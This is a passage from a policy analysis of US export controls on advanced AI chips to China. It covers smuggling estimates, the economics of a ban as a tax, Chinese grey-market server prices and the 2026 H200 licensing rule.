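For the same reason, Barath Harithas describes the controls as "just one half of a paired strategy" in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. The other half is building as much computing capacity as possible in the United States and allied countries. If American companies stopped building data centres, China would still be catching up, though slowly, even under a perfectly enforced ban.

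### How much withholding is enough

Most supporters of denial never promised to prevent smuggling or to keep China from building a good model, though critics often cite either as proof that the controls have failed. Amodei wrote his essay days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips, but he did not believe the controls were designed to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands. He expected that building AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips, costing tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He was concerned about China getting that many chips, and argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

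Harithas bases a similar standard on the size of training runs. He estimated that China could already assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips, equal to the largest American one at the time, by combining smuggled chips, the weaker models Nvidia was allowed to sell there and Huawei's own. He expected this to stop being enough by about 2030, if a single frontier model then takes millions of chips. The controls are meant to raise the minimum needed beyond what China can assemble this way, and he says the goal is not "a perfect embargo".

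RAND's argument applies even if Chinese models are as good as American ones, which RAND expected to happen during 2025. With roughly ten times the compute, the United States could run about ten times as many copies of a model, each working like an employee in drug research, logistics or AI research.

Suppose that the United States has ten million H100-equivalents and China one million, that each uses half of them to run models, and that one copy of a large model occupies five chips. The Americans can then run a million copies and the Chinese 100,000. (Each copy can serve many users at once, but that is true on both sides.)

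The ten-to-one ratio may overstate China's disadvantage. IAPS puts the American share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15, a ratio of five to one. Counting in H100-equivalents also leaves out memory speed. In the extreme case, if all of China's million H100-equivalents were H20s, it would have about 6.7 million chips, which together could read memory about four-fifths as fast as ten million H100s. China actually has a mixture of chips, but its disadvantage is still probably smaller in running copies of a model than in training one.

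Still, Chinese companies seem to be short of chips for serving customers. A 2026 essay defending the controls, from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, reports that Zhipu AI had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 per cent of their earlier daily level because its servers could not keep up. The essay describes this sort of friction as the purpose of the controls, and argues that they should last long enough for American chips and software to become established in world markets.

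Supporters define "long enough" differently, so a ban could meet one supporter's standard and fail another's. For Amodei, the period ends when AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI. In the Asia Society essay, it ends when foreign customers have committed to American products. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

Amodei's argument is the easiest to check, and the evidence counts against part of it. Feith, who wants stricter controls, cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle value of 660,000. At $27,000 each, the price Nvidia reportedly asked Chinese customers for an H200, 660,000 would cost nearly $18 billion. The smuggling took place over several years, and prosecutors did find some of it, but the estimated total is far more than a few tens of thousands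 of chips.

Even small leaks can sharply reduce the American lead in computing power, because China makes so little itself. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) projects that in 2026 Chinese chip designers will produce about 2.4 units of computing power for every 100 that American designers produce. If no American chips reach China and three-quarters of them stay in the United States, American buyers get 75 units to China's 2.4, or 31 times as much new compute. If smugglers divert just four of the 100 units to China, American buyers get 72 units to China's 6.4, and the ratio falls by nearly two-thirds, to about 11. Whether 11 is enough depends on what the lead is for. In IFP's scenarios with legal sales of a cut-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the ratio falls to four or less.

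### Where the argument could fail

The claims about the importance of compute and who makes chips are factual, and the evidence for both is good. The claim that China cannot catch up soon is a forecast. The last two steps, that withholding chips creates a gap and that the gap creates a lead, are claims about cause and effect. The second is the least certain part of the argument.

AI companies' budgets are strong evidence that compute matters. IAPS cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. Larger training runs have also produced better models for more than a decade, although the companies that could afford them could usually afford the best engineers too. Critics often object that scarcity makes engineers inventive. In Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), John Villasenor argued that the controls may be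 speeding up Chinese progress by forcing companies to use compute more efficiently.

IAPS argues that if having fewer chips were an advantage, governments would tax chip imports and companies would sell off their stock. That refutes the idea that scarcity helps overall, but ingenuity could still make up for part of the loss. Amodei has a better answer to this weaker claim. He argues that when a new method halves the cost of a given result, companies spend the saving on a more capable model, so whoever has more chips gains from the method as well. This requires the method to spread, as DeepSeek's did when it published its work. Amodei also concedes that a new kind of training can bring large gains for little money at first, which lets several companies reach the frontier together. He thought R1 had appeared at such a moment. If these moments come often, a country with less compute will keep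 catching up.

A few firms dominate chip production, but that doesn't guarantee control over who gets the chips. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made nearly three million processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip) for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company. RAND estimates that these dies gave China the computing power of about a million H100s. Because production is so concentrated, a single failure to check a customer let through more compute than Epoch AI's middle estimate for all smuggling.

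Control also requires allied governments to agree for years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) studies CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. It finds that the list of banned goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. The Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. Feith describes a similar strain today, with Dutch and Japanese firms selling China chipmaking equipment, parts and servicing that the United States is trying to withhold.

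McGuire forecasts that China cannot catch up. Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's production, he finds that it would make only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2027. But he attributes Huawei's difficulties largely to the controls on chipmaking equipment, so his forecast depends on those controls holding. It also assumes that both companies follow their published plans. Harithas warns against assuming that China will follow the path others took, but also recalls that IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography in the 1980s because they thought optical methods were near their limit. They were wrong, and a Chinese bet on some unusual technology could fail in the same way.

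Having more compute does not guarantee a lead in AI. A country's total is a poor guide to what its best laboratory has, because a government can give one company most of the country's chips. Anthropic itself puts American models only "at least several months" ahead, despite a much larger advantage in hardware. It blames smuggling, chips rented abroad and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. If it is right about distillation, the argument also depends on the leader being able to keep others from copying its models, and export controls on chips do little to ensure that.

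Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the last step more directly in the ChinAI piece *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He notes that Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 in his essay, while Anthropic, in a paper a year later, expected it by 2028. Ding's research found that armies and economies took decades to absorb earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. If AI spreads as slowly, a lead of a year or two in the best models would matter little, and the long-term drawbacks of the controls, above all a more independent Chinese chip industry, would matter more.

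Amodei would reply that electricity did not help to invent better electricity. If AI systems can speed up AI research, a short lead may grow before others can catch up. Ding grants that this could make AI different. His main evidence against it is that a team of three engineers at OpenAI had to reorganise its work around AI-written code, which is weak evidence for a forecast in either direction. People who expect AI to improve itself within a few years have good reason to favour denying China advanced chips, and most of the remaining disagreement is about whether to expect that.

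The premises also don't settle how strict the controls should be. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* makes much the same case for the importance of a compute advantage but recommends allowing limited sales. The argument for complete denial also has to assume that a wider compute gap is always worth more than whatever the sales would bring.

### The embargo of 1941 and the risk of provoking China

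IAPS cites the oil embargo against Japan as a case of successful control, but doesn't mention that Japan then went to war with the United States. Washington cut off the oil in the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops had occupied southern Indochina. Japan's leaders could give up their conquests, run out of fuel, or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies while their navy could still sail. They chose the last, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December to stop the American fleet from interfering. In *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Jeffrey Record (2009) concludes that the Americans overestimated sanctions as a deterrent and underestimated how much fear and honour motivated Japan.

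The investor Ray Dalio applied the lesson to the present in an interview that Fortune (2023) reported, saying "Chips is like oil back then." ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, an interview about the history of sanctions, discusses the danger of what historians call "temporal claustrophobia", a government's sense that time is running out and that it is better to fight now than later.

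Supporters of denial can answer that the oil embargo would have stopped Japan's fleet from moving, while China's armed forces and most of its economy carry on as before without Nvidia's chips. Seizing oil wells would also have solved Japan's problem, but an army that captured TSMC's factories would still depend on the countries it had just alarmed for Dutch machines and for the parts and engineers to keep them running.

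Matt Pottinger, who has written with Amodei in favour of the controls, adds that dependence on imported chips can deter China from war, because it would stand to lose them. His *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* considers restricting chipmaking tools so that China keeps relying on those imports. This reasoning supports denying China the tools more than denying it the chips, because the threat of losing imported AI chips can't deter a country that already gets none.

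The objection is strongest against those who make the boldest claims for denial. If compute will decide which country dominates, as Amodei's essay suggests, China has a good reason to act before the gap becomes permanent. If compute matters less, both the danger of war and the benefit of the ban are smaller. Some supporters openly accept the risk. The Washington Examiner's *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* defends the 2022 rules as necessary and warns of war in the same sentence.

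So far China has responded with trade measures, including restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. According to a critical essay from the Asia Society, replacing part of that supply will take the United States many years and hundreds of billions of dollars. The threat of retaliation has also weakened the controls. In 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, but according to Feith, the administration shelved it after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

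## The case that a ban only raises the price

Chinese companies still want the AI chips they can't legally buy, and traders who get around the rules can charge more for them. Some critics conclude that export controls do little except make chips more expensive in China. David Manheim (2025) gives the most general form of this argument in *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

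Manheim treats AI chips as capital, meaning equipment that earns income, such as a lathe or a lorry. Owners tend to move capital to wherever it earns the most. He argues that a government can hold it back for a while, but only with more and more effort, and that unless the government ends all trade, it can only change relative prices. In his words, "banning things is (usually) just imposing a large tax". He expects smuggling to continue as long as it is very profitable. He compares a ban to the filter in a water jug, which slows the water but can't keep it all in the top half.

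### How a ban works like a tax

Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 in the United States and is worth $60,000 to a Chinese buyer, because that is what he expects to earn with it. Anyone who can get the chip past the ban for less than the $30,000 difference can make a profit. If evasion costs $10,000 a chip and traders compete for customers, the chip will sell in China for about $40,000. The buyer then pays about the same as if the sale were legal and carried a $10,000 tax.

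Some of that cost is for handling: false paperwork, a front company in a third country, a freight agent who asks no questions. Officials also seize some shipments, so a trader has to buy more than one chip for each one that arrives. And people who risk prison want to be paid for it. If h is the handling cost of each chip sent, f the fraction seized, and r the payment for risk on each chip delivered, competition brings the price to

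price in China = (30,000 + h) ÷ (1 − f) + r

If h is $3,000, r is $3,300 and officials seize one chip in ten, the price is about $40,000. If officials start seizing one chip in four and a few prosecutions raise r to $6,000, the price rises to $50,000 and the tax doubles.

How this affects the number of chips sold depends on the buyers. Suppose Chinese companies would buy 60,000 chips at the American price and 2,000 fewer for every $1,000 added to it.

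| Cost of evasion per chip | Price in China | Chips bought | Total spent on evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | 60,000 | None |
| $10,000 | $40,000 | 40,000 | $400 million |
| $15,000 | $45,000 | 30,000 | $450 million |
| $20,000 | $50,000 | 20,000 | $400 million |
| $30,000 | $60,000 | None | None |

Better enforcement reduces the number of chips that get through, even though it never catches every smuggler. It also widens the gap between the two prices, which increases the reward for finding a cheaper way to evade the ban. In the example, the smuggling business grows until evasion costs $15,000 a chip and shrinks after that. A dealer in Shenzhen described the same turning point to the Washington Post. According to *WP*, The Insider's Russian summary of the Post's report, he said tighter supply raises his prices, but beyond a certain point demand becomes very low, which is bad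 for business.

Under a ban, the extra money buyers pay goes to the people who evade it, whereas a government would collect the money from a real tax, as Washington meant to do with its 25 per cent surcharge on the H200. A trader with a better route than his competitors keeps the difference as profit. In July 2025 dealers in China could make more than $100,000 on each server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (Tom's Hardware, 2025), which relayed a Financial Times investigation.

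The economics of illegal drugs gives critics a further argument. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) shows that the less buyers or sellers respond to price, the more it costs society to cut consumption further through enforcement. An earlier version, *The Economic Theory of Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2004), finds that taxing a legal good could reduce output more than the best level of enforcement against an illegal one.

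But the same theory could justify a chip ban. Becker and colleagues conclude that when demand responds little to price, a prohibition is worth enforcing only if the good has a negative value to society as a whole. That condition is hard to meet for drugs, because the user's enjoyment counts as part of society's benefit. An American official who believes that each advanced chip in China harms the United States, and gives no weight to the Chinese buyer's profit, will think that chips easily meet it.

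### What Chinese buyers have paid

Market prices roughly show how large the tax has been. The table lists what dealers asked for a server with eight Nvidia chips, which are B200s in the first row and the newer B300s in the rest. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) of Reuters reported the prices for late 2025 and April 2026. The later figures come from TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* and Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), which relay the Financial Times, the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post.

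| Date | Price in China | Price in the US | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $420,000 to $490,000 | about $300,000 | 1.5 | Tom's Hardware |
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (just under $600,000) | about $500,000 | 1.2 | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | about $550,000 | 1.9 | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | about $400,000 | 2.8 | TechSpot |
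| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 5 to 6 | Tom's Hardware |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 2.5 to 4 | Freedom Bunker |

American prices vary widely, so the ratios are rough. The price in yuan is a better guide, and it rose more than fivefold in about a year. But most of these figures are asking prices from anonymous dealers, and a quote of $3 million isn't evidence that anyone paid that much. The Insider notes that the Shenzhen traders show their stock only after a customer has prepaid.

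In 2025 the critics had the stronger argument. A premium of 20 to 50 per cent annoys a company racing to build AI but hardly cripples it. For customers who rented chips, the ban had added nothing to the price. According to Tom's Hardware's *Five-year-old Nvidia A100 servers triple in price in China*, smuggled chips were once so plentiful that renting one cost less in China than in the United States.

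By mid-2026 that discount had disappeared, and Chinese rents matched or exceeded American ones. Pan and colleagues attribute the rise in server prices partly to strong demand and partly to a crackdown on smuggling that followed the March prosecution of a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Buyers also turned to older equipment, and servers built on the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000.

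After the November rule on remote access, the American and Chinese markets moved in opposite directions. In the United States, the rent on a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19, and unusually many used B300s came up for sale as data-centre operators in Southeast Asia reduced their exposure. In Shenzhen, one dealer had none left to sell or rent. Freedom Bunker calculates that $3 million, the Chinese price of one eight-chip server, would rent the same chips in the United States around the clock for about six years, probably longer than they would stay useful.

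Even at the highest American price in the table, the difference is about $225,000 a chip. If capital moved as easily as Manheim supposes, traders would have bought the unwanted servers and shipped them to Shenzhen until the gap narrowed. They may still do this, since the rule was only two weeks old and new smuggling routes take time to set up.

The ban also works less like a tax and more like a quota when dealers have run out and deliveries take weeks. A company facing a tax can still buy as many chips as it likes at the higher price, whereas under a quota the price rises until enough buyers give up. Much of the $225,000 may then be profit for whoever already has a chip, and further growth in Chinese demand will raise the price without bringing in many more chips.

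### Russian oil and rented clusters

Manheim wrote that the United States could not keep chips from going where people want them, just as it could not stop everyone from buying Russian oil. A commenter he calls Peter, who works on chip export policy, used the same example to argue against him. Peter said that throughout 2024 and 2025, Russia had to sell its oil for about $15 to $20 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark, and also had to pay for longer voyages and a fleet of tankers to evade the sanctions. Although the sanctions leaked badly, trade did not close the price gap.

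The oil case shows that a price gap can last for years in a leaky market, as Peter argues. But it supports chip controls less than it seems to, because Russia kept exporting most of its oil. Western governments wanted that outcome, since they were trying to cut Russia's income without causing a worldwide shortage, whereas chip controls have to reduce the number of chips that get through. A country with working oil wells will keep pumping even if it has to sell at a discount. A company facing a much higher price for chips may buy fewer of them, but we can't infer how many fewer from the oil market.

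Peter also objected that chips aren't a commodity like wheat or crude oil, which is much the same whoever sells it. So few firms can make the best chips, he argued, that officials have only a few sellers to watch. Manheim answered that the oil industry had also been highly concentrated, first under Standard Oil and later under the seven companies that dominated it in the 1950s. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, thought the chip industry was very different because the oil industry has no equivalent of TSMC or ASML.

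Manheim had assumed that Chinese companies could get round a ban by leasing chips abroad through intermediaries. Grunewald's stronger argument was that leading AI developers avoid relying on ordinary rentals because they want lower costs, certainty of supply and control over how the chips are connected. American developers can build their own data centres or make exclusive deals with the big cloud companies. Chinese developers can do neither with the best chips unless they smuggle them. Chinese privacy law also makes it harder to process some data abroad, and distance slows the service to users in China. He also thought that Washington could cut off most of the rental market, and in November 2026 it began trying to do so.

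A developer also cannot build a large cluster from small batches of chips in different places, because the chips in a training run must exchange results constantly. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the largest successful decentralised training run had reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model. A buyer who wants 50,000 chips in one building needs shipments large enough for someone to notice, so the cost of evasion per chip probably rises with the size of the order, which makes the ban like a tax with higher rates for bigger buyers.

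The critics are still right about small buyers. A higher price drives away the least profitable uses first, and a weapons laboratory that needs 300 chips will pay almost anything. The New York Times' *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* (2024) describes dealers who took orders of that size and one who said he had shipped more than 2,000 chips for $103 million, about $50,000 each with the servers included. More than a dozen organisations linked to the Chinese state had bought restricted chips. Raising the price by almost any amount will therefore do little to keep AI chips from the Chinese military.

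Manheim also suggested that China could make up for worse chips with cheap electricity. He argued that a chip that is a quarter as efficient is still worth running if power costs less than a quarter as much. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* attributes a similar view to Nvidia's chief executive. But electricity is a small part of the cost. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so five years of continuous use at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $2,450, less than a tenth of the price of a $30,000 chip. Cheap power would help a country with plenty of weak chips, but Peter replied that China doesn't have enough of those either.

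### Owning chips and using AI

Even if controls keep chips out of China, Manheim doubts this matters much. A data centre can serve customers almost anywhere, so he expects its output to go to whoever pays most. The gains then go to the people who use AI. If Chinese factories can automate with an American model while regulation keeps American firms from doing the same, China benefits more from the chips, whoever owns them. He thinks oil likewise did less for the companies that pumped it than for the countries that built industries on it.

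Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank, makes a similar case. It argues that the AI race now depends on who puts AI to use more quickly and effectively as well as who produces the best model first, and that smaller models become more valuable as companies adopt them for particular jobs. It also holds that better algorithms have made capability less dependent on chips, and cites DeepSeek, which released a strong model at a much lower cost than its American competitors. Villasenor goes further and claims that scarcity encourages this kind of innovation. The usual reply, which Amodei makes, is that a developer with more chips gains from the same discoveries. Chatham House also accepts that the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

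The argument about use rests on a weak assumption that anyone can buy access to the best models. When Manheim pointed out that Chinese companies could use the same chatbots as he did, Grunewald replied that they face barriers to using ChatGPT and Claude and depend heavily on Chinese models, whose developers are short of chips. The Trump administration then added to those barriers in 2026 by restricting foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Beyond Chips*, an analysis from American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. Chinese businesses therefore have no guarantee that they can keep renting American AI.

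Pan and colleagues cite an estimate by Morgan Stanley that Chinese models handled 32 per cent of the world's AI usage in March 2026, measured in tokens. That is impressive for an industry with so little computing power, and it suggests that a chip shortage need not stop people from using AI widely. Wider use also increases the demand for chips, because each extra user takes up computing power that developers need for training.

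### What Manheim conceded

Manheim changed his mind about much of this in the comments and in notes he added to the top of the post. He agreed that the difficulty of renting makes chips much less interchangeable than he had assumed, and that Chinese companies face "effective restrictions" on getting large amounts of compute. He wrote that Grunewald's points made it likely that export controls on chips would matter. After a reader, Steven Byrnes, told him that the water jug's filter doesn't work the way he had described, Manheim gave up his explanation of the physics but kept the economic argument.

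He still thinks the location of chip factories matters little, which was the claim in his title. But he now accepts that buyers can't fully check chips for hidden back doors, so American and Chinese firms will want different suppliers. He did not withdraw his view that investors' profit expectations affect which companies have the most compute more than embargoes do, or that most of the benefit goes to users. He also worries that a fight over hardware makes it harder for governments to cooperate on the dangers of AI. He called the whole question "very much unclear". Citing the post against export controls means citing a position that Manheim has largely abandoned.

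### How large the tax is

The comparison with a tax still holds after these concessions, but it doesn't show that controls fail. Governments tax cigarettes because they expect people to smoke less. In the price example, a ban that adds $30,000 to the cost of a chip ends the trade, and one that adds $1,000 barely affects it.

Many supporters of the controls would accept the comparison to a tax. An analyst interviewed in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says the goal should be to make evasion "costly, risky, and limited in scale", which comes close to describing a high tax. American Action Forum, which is more doubtful about the controls, advises policymakers to see them as a way to slow China down, not stop it. The two disagree mostly about how high the tax is and how much it reduces what China buys.

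The prices at the end of 2026 suggest that the tax had become very high, at least for the newest chips. They are much weaker evidence of how many chips were getting into China. A server could sell for $3 million in Shenzhen because smugglers were bringing in very few, or because they were bringing in as many as before and Chinese companies wanted several times more.

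## The case for selling older chips under licence, and what happened to the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25 per cent. The H200 was then a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. Selling older or weaker chips to a rival under licence is called managed sale, and the US government had already tried it with the much slower H20. Over the next six months officials approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese companies. Only a small share seems to have reached mainland China, largely because the Chinese government would not let the rest in.

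### The argument for selling

Trump said the sales would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. His officials also had a strategic reason, which Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, explained to Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Fox News' *Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm* reported that Mast came away believing the sales would raise America's market share and "widen our gap".

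Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary published in June, explains the argument that selling good chips to China could widen the US lead. If Chinese companies come to depend on Nvidia's second-best chips, they won't bother to develop good ones of their own, and they will always be a step behind. Engineers who have written their software for Nvidia's chips must rewrite much of it to use Huawei's, so most would put off the switch for as long as they could. Huawei would lose revenue and the customers whose complaints help a chipmaker improve.

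Jensen Huang of Nvidia had lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors (paraphrased in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, goes further and claims that the American ban "had been achieving exactly what China wanted", because Beijing cares most about its domestic chipmakers.

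How much a ban helps Huawei depends on how good Huawei already is, and the White House apparently thought it was very good. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted press reports that officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system to be as fast as Nvidia's best and expected Huawei to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If the officials were right, refusing to sell the H200 would deny China little. But Huawei's system links 384 chips to reach that speed, while Nvidia's links 72, and McGuire forecasts that Huawei's output will stay far behind Nvidia's.

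Supporters also say that sales to China pay for American research. Kessler came close to this argument in a BIS press release, where he said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Designing a chip costs the same however many a company sells, so extra customers help to pay for the next design. But Nvidia had plenty of money in 2026. It earned $65.3 billion in profit on $115.8 billion of revenue in the quarter to 25 October, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, and licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent of that revenue. Even if every approved chip had sold at the $27,000 that Nvidia reportedly asked for an H200, the total would have been about $24 billion, or a fifth of one quarter's revenue. Because factories were full, some of those sales would also have replaced sales to other customers.

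Nvidia had a large business in China to protect. Its sales there more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue at 26 per cent in 2021, 13 per cent in 2024 and under 8 per cent in the first nine months of 2025. The share fell between 2021 and 2024 because Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew much faster.

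The last part of the argument concerns how much harm the sales would do. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) starts from an essay by two critics of the sales, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman. They wrote that the right policy depends on whether AI is heading for superintelligence, meaning systems far better than people at all intellectual work, or for a long plateau. If superintelligence is near, delaying a rival by a few years could decide who gets there first, and they would tighten the controls as far as they can be enforced. Brookings accepts this framing but expects a plateau. It argues that larger models were bringing only modest gains and that customers could hardly tell the leading ones apart. On that view, delaying a rival gives no decisive advantage, while losing the sales does real damage.

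That article came out in February 2026, and its evidence was out of date within the year. Models released after it improved quickly, and within months the Trump administration was restricting foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. The article's conclusion could still be right, because fast progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is near. But defending it now requires a different reason, such as Ding's argument that new technologies spread slowly.

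### How the January 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January. Officials review licence applications case by case, and can refuse them, for chips that were already on sale in the United States and fall below the rule's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 against a limit of 21,000. Nvidia's Blackwell chips for data centres are too fast to qualify.

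Only exports from the United States get this easier review. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), officials still presume denial when a seller ships the same chips from another country or moves them within China. They also presume denial for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to be shipped to the United States first to get the easier review for export to China.

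A laboratory in the United States tests a sample from each batch. The laboratory must be headquartered in the country and have no financial stake in the deal. BIS promises a test of "performance and security" in its press release, but the rule requires the laboratory to confirm only the chip's speed, memory and links. The test can therefore reveal that a seller is shipping a faster chip than the licence allows, but not who will use the chip.

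Sending the chips through America also lets the government collect its 25 per cent, which the Bureau's rule doesn't mention. JD Supra describes a separate tariff under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on grounds of national security. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule, so customs officers can charge for a chip when it enters the country, before it leaves for China. The charge probably takes this form because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Some commentators still regard it as an illegal licence fee, according to the February article from Brookings.

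The cap on volume applies to each chip separately. An exporter has to show that the total TPP of a chip sent to China is no more than half the total sent to American customers for use in the United States. The count goes back to the chip's launch, so a model that Americans have stopped buying can still have a large allowance. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a CNAS estimate that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s in the United States. That would allow about one million for China, in addition to AMD's chips. A million H200s equal a million H100-equivalents, which is more than Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the chips smuggled into China up to the end of 2025.

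The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay any American order for any of its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from American users. CNAS doubts anyone can credibly promise this. The buyer can't be a military user and must explain how it screens its own customers. The exporter must name any Chinese companies that will rent the chips remotely. A cloud company that rents out the chips must not pass a model trained on them to anyone not named in the application.

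American officials can check some of these conditions at home, such as those on test results and sales figures. They rely mostly on what a company in China tells the exporter to check the conditions on use. The Bureau says it will routinely confirm the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but it doesn't explain how it would find out who is renting servers in China.

### What opponents expected

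Opponents thought "older" was a misleading word for the H200. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published the day before Trump's announcement, found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the H200's generation. Nvidia advertised its newer Blackwell chips as 30 times better at running models. The Institute for Progress said this figure compared Blackwell at its best with Hopper at its worst, and compared them chip for chip even though an H200 costs much less. It found that, for the same money, the two were nearly equal at running many models, though Blackwell was up to five times better at the work that suits it most. A Chinese company using H200s could build a training cluster as powerful as an American one by spending about 50 per cent more. Huawei's best chip was a weaker substitute,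 since the H200 had about a third more arithmetic speed and about 50 per cent more memory bandwidth.

If a buyer can make up for the lower performance of older chips by buying more of them, the number sold matters more than the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the main question was whether China would get a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), lifting the controls on the H200 would effectively end the US policy of keeping as large a lead as possible.

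The Institute for Progress estimated how much the US lead would shrink. Each figure below is the amount of newly made compute the United States would get in 2026, divided by the amount China would get.

| | No exports and no smuggling | Unlimited H200 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use 8-bit arithmetic | 21 | 4.0 to 1.3 |
| Developers also use 4-bit arithmetic | 49 | 6.7 to 2.1 |

The two rows differ because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which triples the speed of the B300, while Hopper and Huawei chips can't go below eight bits. American companies own most of the Blackwells and would gain most from the change. In late 2025 developers were still training mostly with eight bits. The range within each row comes from different assumptions about Chinese demand. (The summary of the study gives the lowest ratio as 1.2, and the body gives 1.3.)

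The study assumes that Chinese factories will make only 1 to 2 per cent as many AI chips as American companies in 2026, and that H200 imports will add to this output without replacing any of it. In the study, Chinese buyers spend as much as they would have spent on a cut-down Blackwell chip and get 70 per cent as much compute, with up to $15 billion in state support. Where factories are full, making H200s for China also leaves fewer Blackwells for American buyers. The study covers only chips made in one year and leaves out those each country already owns.

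Two of the choices make legal sales look worse than they should. The first column of the table assumes no smuggling, but the second includes some smuggled Blackwells, so H200 sales don't account for all of the fall between them. The part due to smuggling may be large, since a little smuggling cut the ratio by nearly two-thirds in IFP's earlier report on Blackwell sales. A fairer comparison would start from a ban and the smuggling that goes with it.

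The study also assumes that China will let its companies buy. It says that Beijing had not restricted the H200 and China had no chip to match it, so Chinese firms would want large volumes. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the institute estimated that they would buy more than two million chips in a year if nothing limited their purchases. The American cap would have limited Nvidia to about half that number, but the Chinese government set a much lower limit.

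### Approved chips and delivered chips

Mast had defended the White House's strategy in December. By January he was sponsoring the AI Overwatch Act to restrict such sales. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quotes Mast telling Sacks that he could advise Trump to sell H200s if he wanted: "I advise the opposite." On 19 November Mast used his powers as committee chairman to publish the licensing records, which the government normally keeps confidential. The table compares them with what is known about deliveries.

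| Stage | Number of chips | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to export | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 | House committee |
| US officials approved | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 | House committee |
| Chinese buyers had received | None | By mid-May 2026 | Brookings |
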